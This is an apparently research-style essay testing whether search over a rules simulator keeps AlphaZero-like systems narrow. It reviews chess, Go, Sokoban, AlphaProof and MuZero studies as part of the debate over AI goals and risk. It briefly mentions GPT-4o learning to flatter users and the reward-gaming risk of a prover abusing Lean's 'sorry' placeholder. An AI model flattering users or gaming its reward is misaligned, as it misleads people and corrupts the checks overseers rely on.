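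This is a good argument against expecting a chess program to develop goals in the real world, though some of the supporting evidence is weaker. The post claims that a chess bot doesn't represent the boards it receives as coming from the same game, but AlphaZero's network takes the last eight positions as input, and its search keeps part of the tree from one move to the next.

Whether AlphaZero has a goal depends partly on what "goal" means. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system seems goal-directed to us when we can best model it as maximizing expected utility. We model chess programs this way, but not bottle caps. Such a definition needs some limit on which utility functions count. Shah showed that any behaviour maximizes a function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, so even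 a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function.

*Chess bots do not have goals* counts something as a goal only if it has a simple description. "It is trying to win" is simple, and it predicts AlphaZero's choices between chess moves extremely well, but it poorly predicts what AlphaZero will do about anything else. People who disagree about whether AlphaZero has a goal can accept both facts and differ only over whether a goal must also predict behavior outside the game.

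The post partly responded to *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Problem* argues that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. The post's author suspected that people at MIRI think even a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimization. A commenter at MIRI who had worked on the essay had never heard anyone say so. The commenter recalled that the essay used chess to answer two common objections, that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue an aim reliably over a long period. On this view, chess programs do pursue goals, and they are safe because they have so few possible outputs. Someone could list every output in advance and check that none is dangerous.

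AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 possible outputs, so the list would be short. But checking outputs one at a time can miss what they do in combination. In the death-threat puzzle, a sequence of stones might be threatening even though no single stone is. With 250 options per move, there are about 10²⁴ possible ten-move sequences. A language model also picks each word from a fixed list. A small set of outputs is reassuring only if combinations of them can't do much either, which depends on who or what receives them.

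The post's author blamed the narrowness of the training environment and rejected the number of outputs as the criterion. A language model trained to play chess might become good at it, but the author expected no desire to win to appear in its other behaviour, because the training wouldn't reward one. Another commenter compared AlphaGo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that learned to win users' approval by flattering them. AlphaGo learns almost nothing about its opponent from the stones, whereas GPT-4o learned from huge amounts of human text. This fits the case of the simulated human, where exposure to people's reactions would teach AlphaGo to exploit them.

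Neither of these explanations depends on the rules simulator. If narrow training keeps a chess program harmless, a program with the same training and no search should be equally harmless. If a small set of outputs keeps it harmless, any program that can only output chess moves should be harmless too. Both explanations therefore predict that AlphaZero's network would stay inside its game without the search.

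## Does the narrowness go away when the search is taken out?

If AlphaZero is narrow because it searches over a rules simulator, similar systems that don't search should be broader. Researchers have built many such systems, including AlphaZero-style networks with the search switched off, systems that learned to copy the judgements of a program that searches, and systems that never involved search at any stage.

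### AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off

The simplest test is to let the network choose moves without search. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues had the network play the move it gave the highest probability, and compared its Elo rating with the full program's. A lead of 200 Elo points means the stronger player should win about three games in four.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
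| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points. For a rating gap of d, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), so the raw network should win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula isn't reliable for gaps this large. The raw network is still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version that beat the European champion, which did use search.

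Without its search, AlphaGo Zero is much weaker at Go and no better at anything else. This is expected, because switching off the search doesn't change what the network has learned or add any outputs. The scope of its plans is less certain, because the closure argument covers only positions in the search tree, not any planning that the raw network does by itself.

### How a search can teach a network to plan

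AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays well because it learned to approximate in one pass the results of searches that each took hundreds of simulations. Researchers call this *amortization*. The engineers run the searches once, during training, and the network can then apply what it learned from them to new positions.

Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network can approximate the results of such a deep search in a single pass. The network may learn a huge number of rules of thumb that usually match the search's results. It might also learn to look ahead internally. The simulator objection is about planners, so the network without search is a good test of it only if the network itself does some planning.

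### Grandmaster-level chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can learn to predict the results of a search. They took 10 million human games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and, at 50 milliseconds per move, would have taken a single machine 8,864 days.

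The largest network is a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position written as text and one possible move, it predicts which of 128 bands the chance of winning falls into. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

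Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, with and without their searches:

| Program | Searches? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
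| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer's Lichess rating was only 2299 against other programs, perhaps because programs don't resign lost games and exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more fully than people do. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. When several moves are almost certain to win, it sometimes switches between plans and fails to win.

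Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed the last two problems with extra code that runs Stockfish in overwhelmingly winning positions and plays its top move, so the transformer doesn't play entirely without search. The transformer also relies on ordinary software to list the legal moves. It never matched Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't know whether a larger network would.

This is a fairly good test of the strong version of the simulator objection, because Ruoss and colleagues' transformer chooses almost all its moves without searching and can still only evaluate chess moves. But its training depended on search, since Stockfish's searches produced all the training data.

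### Looking for look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether Leela's policy network plans without search. In each of its 15 layers, the network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check what it stores about a particular square.

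The study uses 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle has one best line of play: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move, called the third move.

Jenner and colleagues first tested which activations matter by replacing some of them. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra pawn, and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original position. Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds the network gave the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

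They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. It is one number out of about 1.5 million of its type. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.

They then used the structure of this connection to design a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read information from the activations. It predicted where the piece would land on the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. A probe can find information that a network never uses, but the earlier experiments showed that disrupting this square makes the network favor the correct move less.

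These results are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead should matter. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. They also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives as a search does.

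Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network looks ahead. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line of moves, the network often switched to another. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit. But the connection that Jenner and colleagues identified was much less important in other types of puzzle, so the network doesn't seem to use one look-ahead procedure everywhere.

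The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. When they repeated the tests from the 2024 study on these puzzles, they still found the signs of look-ahead, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

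Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was overriding the solutions, many of which involve a sacrifice. They adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So we can't tell from evidence of look-ahead inside a network how much of its play comes from looking ahead.

### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Leela's network learned from the results of searches, so it may have picked up planning from them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that wasn't trained on search results. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

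The agent is *model-free*, meaning engineers gave it no simulator to search with and no separate network for predicting what its actions will do. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. Before each action, it runs its internal state through the same three layers three times.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to decide what to do. They trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions from the activations usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

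The routes also improved when the agent had more time to compute before moving. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

Next, the researchers tried to change the agent's plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's activations so that it would represent the long route as its plan. When they changed the planned route for the agent itself, it took the long way and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. When they changed the planned route for a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Changes of a similar size in random directions worked at most 34% of the time on average.

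These interventions are strong evidence that the plans affect what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker. It is mainly examples, such as one where the agent seems to start on a blocked route and then replace it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

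Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, so they are part of a learned model of the game. The network uses them to extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

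A network can therefore learn to plan without querying a search program or a rules simulator. These networks plan at least some of the time and are still narrow, which makes them relevant to the simulator objection.

### How internal planning differs from searching

AlphaZero's search works with complete, legal positions, whereas the Sokoban agent's plan is a set of directions attached to squares, and no program checks it. Bush and colleagues found that the agent's plans often contain flaws, such as a missing step in the middle of a route. A search tree can't have such a gap because the simulator computes each position from the one before.

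A search can also correct the network's mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a newer Leela network gives a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that delivers checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture that doesn't. By itself, the network plays the pawn capture, but as soon as a search tried the queen move, the simulator would return a win.

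A search can also make use of extra computing time much more easily than a network alone. AlphaZero can run more simulations on a difficult position, but Leela's network passes every position through the same number of layers. The Sokoban agent is between the two, because it can keep refining its plan while it stands still.

The most important difference for the simulator objection is that these networks' activations don't have to represent legal positions, or even anything in the game. If the simulator were the only thing keeping plans inside the game, we might expect these networks' plans to reach beyond it. So far, researchers have found only plans made of chess moves and box pushes, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because their probes were designed to find only those kinds of plans.

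### A chess network on unfamiliar boards

A chess network could be broader than AlphaZero in a more modest way, by coping with kinds of chess it wasn't trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed unusual positions from the training data, such as those with three white queens. Unlike Ruoss and colleagues, they also let the network output illegal moves, so no rules program corrected its choices.

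The network had learned the rules well. On puzzles with these unusual combinations of pieces, 99.6% of its moves were legal. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were still legal, but few were good, with only 2% matching Stockfish's first choice.

Mészáros and colleagues then had it play two variants of chess. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related program in Horde:

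| Game | Legal moves | Place out of six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 |

The network can play a little beyond the game it trained on. It won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black, although Horde has a different objective. But Horde is played on a chessboard with chess pieces, and the network cannot take in or produce anything else.

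The Chess960 results are also the opposite of what we would expect if the strong version of the objection were true. The network kept nearly the same rating on Lichess but fell behind programs that search. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches for the best move in both standard chess and Chess960, while people rely more on familiar patterns and memorized openings. Here, search seems to help a program adapt to an unfamiliar starting position.

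### Agents that never search

The chess networks all learned from a search in some way. Several well-known game-playing agents didn't, and they choose their actions without a simulator, using only their network and what they can observe. They learned by playing, so a game program still produced their training data.

DQN, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates the value of each joystick action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, so the method applies to many games. But it trained a separate network for each game, so a network trained on Breakout can't play Space Invaders well.

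OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game, in 2019. Dota 2 has hidden information and its games are far longer than chess games, and the agent had to coordinate five characters. It was narrow even within Dota 2, because OpenAI trained it on only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. OpenAI used the same learning algorithm to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but had to train a separate network to do it.

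Also in 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players at StarCraft II, a war game in which players choose one of three races. It first learned from records of human games and then from playing against other versions of itself. DeepMind trained a separate main agent to play each race and no other, whereas a professional who plays one race can at least try the others.

None of these agents could do anything useful outside its game without more training. A system can therefore be just as narrow as AlphaZero without searching over a simulator, so the strong version of the simulator objection is wrong.

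We can't tell from this what does make the agents narrow, because they share AlphaZero's other possible causes of narrowness: a fixed format for inputs and actions, and training data and rewards from a single game. They also aren't evidence that a planner with access to the wider world would stay on its task, because they had no such access.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI language model, on chess. Without search, it solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached a Lichess rating of 1755 against other programs. It is much worse at chess than their own network, but it can also translate French and write poetry. Neither network searches, so search can't explain why one is so much broader. The training data may explain it, since OpenAI trained its model on a huge range of text, while Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs only on chess positions. But the networks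 also differ in their inputs and outputs, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training data and format.

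## What happens when engineers supply a different simulator?

Engineers can also keep AlphaZero's search but give it a simulator with different rules. If the simulator sets the system's limits, changing the simulator should change those limits.

### Nine new versions of chess

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, made nine small changes to the rules of chess to see which would make the game more interesting. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, helped them judge the results. The table also gives the value of a knight and a queen in pawns, which Tomašev and colleagues estimated by fitting a simple formula to 10,000 fast AlphaZero games per variant. The formula predicts who wins from the number of pieces each side has.

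| Variant | Change to the rules | Knight | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | None | 3.05 | 9.50 |
| No-castling | Players can never castle | 2.97 | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | Players can't castle in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns can't move two squares at once | 2.95 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins the game | 2.95 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 9.42 |
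| Pawn-back | Pawns can also move back one square | 2.65 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third row | 2.72 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move one square sideways | 1.80 | 5.92 |

Each of these changes takes little code, but Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for every variant. Each network trained for a million steps of 4,096 examples each, or about 4.1 billion examples in total. Each self-play position supplied 0.12 examples on average, which implies about 34 billion positions per variant, each with a search of 800 simulations. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to simulating decades of human play within a day.

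The search itself needed no training because it takes the rules from the simulator, so it follows the new rules from its first simulation. It can include sideways pawn moves in its plans for Pawn-sideways as soon as the simulator allows them, though it never could in classical chess.

The network's priors and values don't adjust in this way, because they depend on parameters trained under the old rules. Suppose engineers attached the classical network to a simulator for Stalemate=win, which has the same legal moves as classical chess. When the search reached a stalemate, it would back up a win instead of a draw. But the network would still rate many of the positions leading up to it as draws, because that is how they ended in its training games. The program would find the win from a few moves away but probably miss it from further back.

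Outdated priors can also keep the search from trying good moves. In Pawn-sideways, 11.4% of the moves AlphaZero played were sideways pawn moves, and 99.6% of games had at least one. A classical network was never trained to give such moves sensible probabilities. If it gave one a prior of 0.001, the bonus in the selection formula would be only 1.25 × 0.001 × √800 = 0.035 after 800 simulations. If untried moves start with an average value of 0, the search would not try this one in those 800 simulations as long as another move kept an average above 0.035.

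The trained networks have quite different priors. The Pawn one square network puts 60% of its first-move probability on four pawn moves (d3, e3, c3 and h3), compared with 13% for the classical network. The Torpedo network puts 66% on moving the queen's pawn two squares, compared with 38% for the classical network.

Tomašev and colleagues had no other strong players of these variants to test the networks against, so they could only assume that the networks were all about equally strong. They also kept the same board, pieces and starting position, which makes this an easy test of the method's range. Even so, the test distinguishes the scope of the plans, which changed with the simulator, from the range of the trained agent, which depended on what the network had trained on. The simulator objection tends to combine the two.

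### One network for many versions of Go

A trained agent can cover several sets of rules if its training includes them. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns through self-play and tree search as AlphaZero does. Wu varied the rules at random from one training game to the next:

- whether and how players may repeat an earlier position (the ko rule)
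- whether a player may make a move that removes their own stones (suicide)
- how many points the second player receives as compensation for going second (komi)

Some games also used boards smaller than the standard 19 × 19. A single network learned to play all these versions. Marcus had complained in 2018 that the AlphaGo programs couldn't play on a board of another size, but KataGo can.

The network's design helped because most of its layers apply the same small pattern detectors at every point and so don't need a fixed board size. Wu added layers that summarize the whole board, and one of these summaries accounts for the board's width.

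Almost all the other major reproductions of AlphaZero in Go used a fixed board size and fixed rules. Writing a simulator that handles several board sizes is easy, but a network trained only on 19 × 19 boards would have no experience of the others. Training on varied board sizes and rules let the agent play more versions of Go, and tree search didn't prevent this.

Despite this breadth, KataGo took relatively little computation to train. Its main training run lasted 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, or about 1.4 processor-years. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's Go training would have taken one of Google's AI chips about 41 years. But KataGo still plays only Go, and it can handle only the variations Wu chose to include.

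### Programs that read the rules

Researchers in *general game playing* try to build programs that can play any game, without knowing in advance which one it will be. The program receives the rules in a formal language, and no engineer adapts it to the game.

The best-known language is Stanford's Game Description Language (GDL), introduced with an international competition in 2005. According to *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020), it can describe any finite, turn-based game with perfect information and no chance. GDL has no built-in boards, cards or even arithmetic, so each description has to define whatever the game needs. A game-playing program works out the legal moves and the next position from these definitions by logical inference.

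A later version added chance and hidden information. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022) recounts a proof that this version can represent any finite extensive-form game. The extensive form is game theory's standard format for situations where people make choices in turn, so it covers auctions and negotiations as well as board games. But the proof relies on essentially writing out the whole game tree as logical statements, which nobody could do for chess, so it doesn't show what a program can use in practice.

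*Learning to Play* considers AlphaZero less general than general game players, because engineers design its input and output layers by hand, while those systems generate theirs from the rules. Nothing in AlphaZero's search prevents engineers from combining the two approaches. A single interpreter could compute legal moves, next positions and results for any game description, and another program could derive the network's input and output format from the same description. Training would then produce a separate player for each game.

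In such a system, engineers write the interpreter once and supply the rules of each game as data. The closure argument would still apply, so each search would stay within the game described. But we could no longer identify that game from the code that computes the positions, so we would learn little about how narrow the system is from the fact that its simulator is hand-coded.

### Matrix multiplication and sorting as games

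DeepMind found its faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and sorting by turning each task into a single-player game. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the game for matrix multiplication. Matrices are grids of numbers, and the usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven.

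The game starts with a three-dimensional array S₀ that describes the multiplication task. On each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, and the simulator computes

S_t = S_{t−1} − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

where u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the array formed by multiplying every combination of entries from the three lists. The player wins by reducing the array to zeros. The pieces subtracted along the way then add up to S₀, which guarantees that they form a correct algorithm. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game means a faster algorithm. The player loses a point for every move.

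The rules fit on one line, but most interesting cases allow more than 10¹² moves, so the program, AlphaTensor, samples moves instead of considering them all. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49 in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Fawzi and colleagues trained one agent on all matrix sizes up to five, which improved its results because it could reuse what it learned from one size on another. As with KataGo, varied training produced a broader agent.

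*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which writes short programs in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. A position consists of the program so far and the contents of the computer's memory after running it on test inputs. A move adds one legal instruction. The reward depends on whether the program gives the right outputs and how fast it runs.

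AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, where the best human version needed 18, and one that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. Engineers have added AlphaDev's algorithms for sorting three, four and five numbers to a standard C++ library that several million people use. Assembly language can express any software, but AlphaDev used only a subset of the instructions and had tests for only a few small tasks.

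For some tasks, AlphaDev's reward also depended on the physical world, because Mankowitz and colleagues measured how long its programs took to run on 100 different machines. If a program ran faster because of a quirk in those processors, training would favour it, even though no engineer had written that quirk into the rules. The search would still compare only assembly programs.

### Does a hand-coded simulator mean a narrow domain?

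AlphaProof is the hardest case for the view that tree search keeps a system within games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof combines a tree search inspired by AlphaZero with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A position is a list of what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a line of text telling Lean to carry out a proof step. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the exact next position. Lean's kernel, a small trusted part of the program, verifies the finished proof.

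Lean therefore serves as a rules simulator, but it can represent far more than a board game can. Mathematicians have used it and similar programs to check large parts of mathematics, and Hubert and colleagues mention that such tools have also verified a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. AlphaProof's moves are text, so it doesn't choose from a fixed list as AlphaZero does.

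AlphaProof's training was correspondingly broad. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words or symbols) of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps from proofs written by humans. A language model translated about a million mathematics problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. This last stage took about 80,000 chip-days.

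At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. But AlphaProof took two to three days per problem, and experts had to translate the problems into Lean by hand.

Most of AlphaProof's limits do not come from Lean. On past Olympiad problems, it eventually solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra but only 20.3% in combinatorics, although Lean checks all three in the same way. Hubert and colleagues left out geometry because of gaps in Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users have built. They say AlphaProof mainly succeeds at competition problems, which draw on a known set of concepts, while research often requires new ones.

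The closure argument still applies to AlphaProof. Every node in its search tree is a valid Lean proof state, so the search can't compare proving a theorem with persuading a judge to accept a bad proof. But a plan made only of proof steps can be about almost anything people can describe mathematically. If someone wrote a model of an auction in Lean, AlphaProof could look for a proof that a certain bidding strategy always wins, though the result would affect a real auction only if somebody used it.

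The simulator also has to define a win correctly. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets users leave a gap in a proof. A program rewarded for finishing proofs could use it to finish every one, so Hubert and colleagues made the environment reject any tactic that relies on it.

A hand-coded simulator can therefore support a very wide domain, and chess is narrow because its rules cover so little. The weak version of the simulator objection still holds, because Lean would keep the search within formal mathematics whatever the network had learned.

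### When a language model writes the rules

All these systems depended on people to write the simulator. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave that job to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. For each new game, their system works like this:

1. Gemini receives the rules in ordinary English and records of five games.
2. It writes a Python program that computes the legal moves, the next position, the result and what each player can see.
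3. The system tests the program against every move in the five records. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the program.
4. Once the program passes every test, or Gemini runs out of attempts, a Monte Carlo tree search uses it to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

For games with hidden information, Gemini also writes code that guesses what the player can't see, such as an opponent's cards. The system doesn't train a neural network for each game. To evaluate a new position, the search either plays ten random games from it or uses a scoring function that Gemini wrote.

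Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, including four that they invented so that Gemini couldn't have been trained on them. Both players can see everything in five of the games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon and new variants of tic-tac-toe and chess. Gemini wrote a correct simulator for all five. The search played about as well with Gemini's code as with the real game code, and it beat Gemini when Gemini chose moves directly.

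The other five were Leduc poker (a tiny version of poker), a bargaining game, gin rummy and two invented games, Quadranto and Hand of War. The system beat or matched Gemini in all of them except Hand of War. It never learned gin rummy properly, even after 500 calls to the language model. Its simulator's accuracy on new moves was 79% according to the paper's text and about 75% according to a table, and Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the complicated scoring caused the trouble. The system still beat Gemini, which was a very weak gin rummy player. The results show that the system can take up new games quickly, but not that it can match AlphaZero's strength, because none of the opponents was a strong specialist program.

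*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the method's success on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that a simulator's accuracy in tests on randomly played games doesn't show whether it will support good play. Such tests can easily miss rare rules. Suppose a rule matters on one move in 10,000. Five random games of 100 moves each would have about a 5% chance of including it. A simulator without it would be right on 99.99% of moves, but a strong opponent could still win by using that rule.

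Other researchers have reduced the compute the approach needs and extended it beyond board games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models to write the simulators. *Mind-Studio* (2026) has a language model write programs that predict what will happen in Atari games, and checks the predictions against the real games pixel by pixel.

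In Lehrach and colleagues' system, engineers still supply the search, the list of functions that every simulator must contain, and the real game code that produced the five records. People also wrote the rules in English and chose the games. But they no longer supply f, the function that computes the next position, and the closure argument depends on that function.

The argument holds for any single search, no matter who wrote the simulator f. But it doesn't cover the language model, which can write a simulator of something else before the next search. Lehrach and colleagues mention work that used language models to help turn everyday negotiations and the story of *Romeo and Juliet* into game trees. A search over such a tree compares plans that include what people will do.

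AlphaZero stays within chess partly because its engineers chose the simulator and AlphaZero can't replace it. If a system can write its own simulators, the scope of its plans depends on what its language model can express in code, and their quality on how well the system can check that code against the world.

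## What did MuZero show once the simulator was learned?

MuZero learns from experience what its actions lead to and searches over its own predictions, whereas a search that uses a simulator written by a language model still runs on exact code. DeepMind kept most of AlphaZero's design, including the tree search and the style of network, so MuZero is close to a controlled experiment on the simulator objection.

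### What the objection predicts

The three senses of "narrow" lead to three different predictions.

If the need for a rules simulator limits where the method can be used, engineers should be able to use MuZero on problems where they couldn't use AlphaZero. This prediction follows from the complaint by DeepMind's researchers that successful planners all depend on known rules, from Stein's point about robots in unfamiliar buildings, and from the strong version of the objection.

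Only the strong version of the claim, that the simulator is *the* cause of the trained agent's narrowness, implies that a MuZero network that learned chess should be able to do at least something else. This prediction was never very plausible, because the simulator didn't determine what AlphaZero's network could take in or produce.

If the simulator limits the scope of the plans, MuZero's plans should start to include events that the rules of the game leave out. The strong version also implies this.

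The weak version makes none of these predictions, because something else could also confine MuZero. But without a rules simulator in the search, the closure argument no longer guarantees that MuZero's plans stay inside the game. If they do, something else must keep them there.

### Three learned functions

MuZero's model has three parts, which are all neural networks:

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations, such as board positions or Atari screens, into a *hidden state*, which is an array of numbers.
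- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

In symbols:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

Here o₁ to o_t are the observations so far, a^k is the action at imagined step k, and r^k is the predicted reward. The function g now does what the rules function f did in the closure argument, and f here is a different function.

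MuZero's search tree contains hidden states instead of boards or screens. The search starts from s⁰ and selects moves much as AlphaZero does. When it reaches a move it hasn't tried, it runs g once to get a new hidden state and f once to evaluate that state.

Atari games award points throughout play, and their scores can be very large, so DeepMind had to change the backup. Suppose a simulation goes three steps, g predicts rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and f gives the last hidden state a value of 50. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.997, so the first move receives

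0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 0 + 0.997³ × 50 = 59.5

The search then rescales the average values to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest averages in the tree so far. If the lowest is 40 and the highest is 80, an average of 59.5 becomes (59.5 − 40) / (80 − 40) ≈ 0.49. This lets the same selection formula work for games with very different scores.

### Training on reward, value and policy

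To train the model, the program picks a moment t from a saved game and uses h to compute the hidden state. It then applies g five times, using the five actions that the player really took next. At the start and after each step, it compares the model's predictions with what happened in the game and what the search recommended there:

l = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ l_r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l_v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l_p(π_(t+k), p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

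The three terms in the brackets measure the errors in reward, value and policy. The real reward is u, and π is the list of move probabilities from the search, as in AlphaZero. In board games, z is the final result, and the engineers leave out the reward term because there is no score until the game ends. In Atari, z is the sum of the rewards over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

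MuZero's hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. No term in the training loss compares it with the real position. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that it doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

### How MuZero replaces AlphaZero's uses of the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules for three jobs, and MuZero handles each of them differently:

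| Job | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next position | The simulator computes it exactly | g predicts a hidden state |
| Legal moves | The simulator lists them at every node | The game lists them for the current position only |
| End and result | The simulator stops the search and gives the true result | The search carries on and uses the predicted value |

MuZero's search can therefore consider illegal moves after the current position. It rarely spends much time on them, because the network quickly learns to give a low probability to moves that never occur in its training games. But if the search does consider moving a bishop like a knight, g still returns a hidden state, even though no chess position corresponds to it.

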